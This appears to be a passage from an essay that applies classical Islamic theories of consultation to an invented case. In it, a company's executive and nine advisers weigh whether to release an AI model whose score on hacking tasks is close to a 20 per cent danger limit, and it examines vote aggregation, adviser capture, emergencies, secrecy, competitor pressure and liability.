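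The expert question is whether the model has crossed the limit. Its score is below 20 per cent, but 200 tasks are only a sample. The standard error, which measures how far such a score typically strays from the true rate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.18\times 0.82}{200}}\approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 percentage points. If the tasks are a fair sample, there is roughly one chance in four that the true rate is above 20 per cent. Three of the advisers are security testers who think the problem is worse than that. They gave the model two days and basic tools, while criminals would have months and better ones.

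If the model is under the limit, the choice of action is whether to accept the remaining risk. Hospitals run old software that they could mostly repair in three months. Releasing the model now would help many programmers, but also anyone who wanted to attack a hospital before the repairs.

| Advisers | Is the model under the limit? | If so, is the remaining risk acceptable? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
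| Three security testers | No | Yes | Delay |
| A hospital group's head of security, a patients' representative and a lawyer | Yes | No | Delay |
| Three senior managers of the company | Yes | Yes | Release |
| Majority | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | Delay, 6 to 3 |

Most advisers think the model is under the limit, and most would accept the remaining risk, yet most want to delay the release. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. It arises because the advisers who want delay have different reasons, and no single reason has majority support. Following the majority therefore leads to release if the advisers vote on each question, but to delay if they vote on the result. Binding consultation most naturally means voting on the result, but a charter should specify this.

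The jury theorem does not fit this case, because the six in the majority did not independently answer the same question. If they had, six out of nine would be a large enough majority that even an unusually reliable leader might do well to defer to it.

The theories give these results:

| View | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The executive, after hearing all nine | He may release or delay |
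| Binding | The majority of the nine | Delay |
| Competence (al-Duri) | The majority, because the executive is not a mujtahid | Delay |
| Subject (al-Nabhani) | The soundest expert opinion on the limit, then the majority on the risk | Delay if he finds the testers right, otherwise release |
| Agreement | The charter | Delay for ninety days, after which he decides |

Under the advisory view, the executive may release the model, but he needs better reasons than his sales targets. Ibn Taymiyya would have him hear each adviser's reasons and choose the opinion closest to the Qur'an and the Prophet's example. AbuTaleb and colleagues cite a legal maxim that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits, which favours delay. Their other rules give less clear guidance. Under one, definite harms outweigh speculative benefits, but here the benefit is fairly certain and the harm is only possible.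 Under another, adopting AI is less urgent where people can manage without it, and programmers can still look for flaws by hand, though more slowly. An honest executive could decide either to release the model or to delay it.

Al-Duri's rule concerns legal learning, which the executive lacks. Extending it to technical learning is a further inference, but an executive who had spent twenty years testing software might then claim the right to judge whether the model had crossed the limit. His experience would give him no special claim to decide how much danger patients should accept. If he knew little about testing, then by al-Juwayni's reasoning he would turn to the three testers, who know most, rather than the majority.

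Al-Nabhani's rule gives the strangest result, because it can let the executive release the model although six of his nine advisers told him not to. If he agrees with the testers about the limit, the company's own rule forbids the release. If he disagrees, the advisers vote on the remaining risk and accept it by six to three, so he may release the model.

### If the executive chooses the advisers

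Suppose the executive appoints the nine advisers himself. If six of them still oppose him, their objection is stronger evidence than before, because he presumably did not choose people he expected to disagree with him. But their opposition protects the public much less, because he can replace them. If he replaces one opponent with an ally, only five oppose him, which is less than two thirds, and the charter no longer delays the release. If he replaces two, the majority favours release, and binding consultation requires him to proceed as he wanted.

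A critic could argue that this makes binding consultation worse than advisory consultation, because an executive who follows advisers he has captured can claim that he only obeyed them, while one who overrules honest advisers has to defend the decision as his own.

The best reply is that capture spoils advisory consultation too, since captured advisers give flattering advice, and that the remedy is the same in both cases. The board should appoint the advisers, or different groups should each choose some of them, and nobody should be able to dismiss one while a release is pending. Kannike and Fahm would need rules like these to make their oversight bodies independent in practice. But no rule can stop advisers from becoming friends with the executive, and those who have lunch with him every month will probably come to share much of his outlook.

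### If there is an hour to decide

*AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) reports that Islamic jurists spend months or years on a new question, while medical AI changes within weeks or months. It also reports that no Islamic scholarly body has a mechanism for keeping up with these changes.

The mismatch is real, but it has little bearing on whether consultation should be binding. A leader waits as long for the jurists' answer whether he has to follow it or only hear it. Once they have answered, nine people can vote in ten minutes, which may well be quicker than persuading one stubborn person.

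An emergency is a harder case. Suppose criminals have hacked forty hospitals, and the hospitals ask for the model because it could find the flaw the criminals used. The executive has an hour to decide. Under the advisory view, he calls whichever advisers he can reach and then decides. Under the binding view, he needs a majority, and there may not be time to show nine people the evidence.

Jurists have a maxim that necessity makes forbidden things permissible, but only to the extent of the necessity. Under this maxim, the executive could give the hospitals' security staff access to the model for as long as the attack lasted, but he could not use the attack to justify releasing it to everyone.

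He should also prefer steps he can reverse. Fazal mentions a South Asian mufti who first held that using a loudspeaker invalidated ritual prayer, but later allowed it while discouraging it. A company cannot reverse its decision so easily once people have copied a model's files, though it can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers.

The charter could deal with emergencies by letting the executive grant limited access on its own authority and ending that access after two days unless a majority renews it. The deadline has to be short, because a measure that has been in force for twenty months, like the Bahraini king's decree on nationality cases, is much harder to reject.

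### If the test results must stay secret

Criminals might learn from a full account of the tests which attacks the model performs best, so the company has a good reason not to publish it. This is an argument against asking the public to decide whether the model has crossed the limit, but not against asking nine advisers who have promised to keep the results confidential. The Prophet consulted about war even though, according to his Companion Ka'b ibn Malik, he usually concealed where a military expedition was going.

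Secrecy weakens advisory consultation more than binding consultation. If six advisers can stop the release, they can do so in private. If they can only advise against it, an executive who ignores them mainly risks embarrassment, and secrecy removes that risk.

The company could publish how many advisers opposed the release, and how they answered each question, without describing the attacks. Kannike and Fahm want developers to document how their systems make decisions, what data they use and how they may affect society. Most of that information would hardly help a criminal, and a company that withheld all of it would be using security as an excuse.

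The executive might also withhold the results from the advisers, who could then only guess whether the model had crossed the limit. Al-Jassas, who rejected consultation that could never change a decision, would probably have objected to this too.

### If nobody speaks for the patients

If the board replaces the three outsiders with managers who share the senior staff's views, the vote becomes six to three for release, and the binding view requires the executive to release the model. The patients then lose their protection even though no one has broken a rule. The theories that defer to knowledge may still lead to delay, because the testers have not changed their minds.

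This is a serious problem for anyone who bases binding consultation on verse 42:38, "their affair is consultation among them", because the affair is partly the patients' and nobody has asked them. At the Trench, the Prophet put a proposed treaty to the people whose dates would have paid for it, rather than to a vote of his own officers, and abandoned it when they refused.

The company cannot ask every patient, and giving the patients' representative a veto would encourage banks, power stations and airlines to demand one too. A more workable rule would require a majority of the nine, including at least one outsider. This rule doesn't change the original case, where the outsiders are already in the majority, but it matters when the company's own people agree and no outsider agrees with them.

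AbuTaleb and colleagues would probably give the patients' representative a smaller role. They warn people without specialist training against drawing conclusions from their method alone, and they leave most of the weighing to scholars who work with technical experts. A scholar can tell the executive that the law values life above property, but has no special knowledge of how much danger a patient would accept in return for better software.

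### If the executive knows more than his advisers

The executive may rightly object that a patients' representative cannot tell whether a score of 18 per cent is reliable. This is a reason not to let her decide whether the model has crossed the limit, but she could still have a say about the risk.

Jurists have met the same problem in medicine. Fazal draws on Mohammed Ghaly, who studies Islamic bioethics. Muftis must understand a subject correctly before they rule on it, but few have any scientific training, so they depend on scientists for the facts about organ transplants or cloning. Ghaly calls these scientists "co-muftis" because they also began to influence what the rulings should be.

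The company's testers could do the same without noticing. A tester who reports that the model is "safe" has judged both how often it completes the tasks and what rate would be too high. The advisers should ask for the rate and its uncertainty, then decide for themselves whether to call the model safe.

A leader who knows more than his advisers can also try to persuade them. AbuTaleb and colleagues retell how King Abdulaziz of Saudi Arabia dealt with religious scholars who feared that radio was sorcery. He had reciters in Mecca read the Qur'an over the air, and the scholars heard them in Riyadh, about 850 kilometres away. This helped persuade them that people could use radio for good.

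The demonstration answered the fear of sorcery well but showed nothing about what else people might broadcast. Similarly, an executive who shows his advisers how well the model repairs software has given them a reason to want it but has not told them what it would do if a criminal used it.

If the advisers understand the evidence and still disagree with him, his expertise probably does not explain why. He and the hospital's head of security may care about different things.

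### If a competitor releases first

AbuTaleb and colleagues write that competitive pressure discourages restraint, and cite Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause as an example. The executive in the invented case could argue that if he waits ninety days, a rival will release an equally capable model, the hospitals will face the same danger, and his company will have lost its customers for nothing.

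Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious attack on hospitals if either company releases its model, and no chance if both wait. Suppose also that the rival has an 80 per cent chance of releasing whatever this company does. If this company waits, the chance of an attack falls from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, which may be too little to justify the delay.

But the nine advisers can do this calculation as well as the executive, and if he is right he should be able to convince some of them. The rival's plans may change what the company ought to do, but they do not show that the executive should decide alone. He also has more reason than his advisers to overestimate the chance that the rival will release, since he wants to release the model.

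In an opinion piece on Amaliah, a British website for Muslim women, the writer attacks the idea behind the executive's argument. She points out that Islamic theology reserves knowledge of the future for God, and calls the claim that AI is inevitable "the sales pitch of technocrats". This is a good answer to someone who treats progress as fate, but not to an executive who has noticed that his rival is hiring salespeople, because his prediction, though it could be wrong, isn't a claim to know God's plans.

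Binding consultation might even make it easier for two companies to wait. A rival that would delay if this company did too needs a promise it can believe. An executive can give one if he needs his advisers' votes to release the model and the rival trusts those advisers, but not if he is free to change his mind. A rival that only wants the customers will release its model anyway and benefit from this company's delay.

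### If the executive will not listen

All these variations assume an executive who wants to do right. The main objection to advisory consultation is that it restrains only such executives. One who has already decided can hear nine advisers and release the model the same afternoon, whatever they say.

TRT World Research Centre's *Governing the Algorithm* broadens this objection. It argues that companies set aside their own ethical guidelines when these conflict with profitable defence contracts, and it calls for democratic oversight instead. The centre belongs to Türkiye's state broadcaster and also recommends the Turkish government's plan to build national AI models. A government that owns a model can ignore its advisers too, so the objection still applies when a state decides instead of a company.

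Defenders of advisory consultation can reply that regular discussion has some influence even on leaders who don't have to follow the advice. *The Majlis al-shura tradition in Islamic public administration* describes such gatherings as a limited check on hierarchy and a constant means of discussion and complaint. A leader who faces the same critics every month may find it easier to give way on small matters than to argue. That pressure probably wouldn't be enough to change a decision about a release worth billions of dollars.

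A stronger reply combines advice with liability. AbuTaleb and colleagues want developers to face legal liability in this life as well as judgment in the next. In the classical rules they describe, the person who directly causes harm is normally liable. Someone who causes it indirectly is liable only if his act was impermissible and its link to the harm is firmly established. A criminal who used the model to shut down a hospital would normally be liable. To hold the company liable as well, the patients would have to show that releasing the model was itself impermissible.

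No jurist seems to have considered such a case, but the choice between the two views of consultation would probably affect the outcome. If the advisers' vote was binding, the executive did wrong by releasing the model against it, and the patients have part of what they need for a claim. If the vote was only advice, he did nothing wrong merely by rejecting it. The patients would then have to show negligence, and a written warning from six advisers would be good evidence of it. Under either view, he has a reason to listen to the advisers if a court can see the warning and he expects to be caught.

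Binding consultation also needs a way to make an unwilling executive comply. The company could set up its computers to require a digital key for any release and give the key to the advisers. The executive could still order an engineer to copy the model's files and publish them another way. But the engineer would know that the advisers had not agreed, and could refuse.
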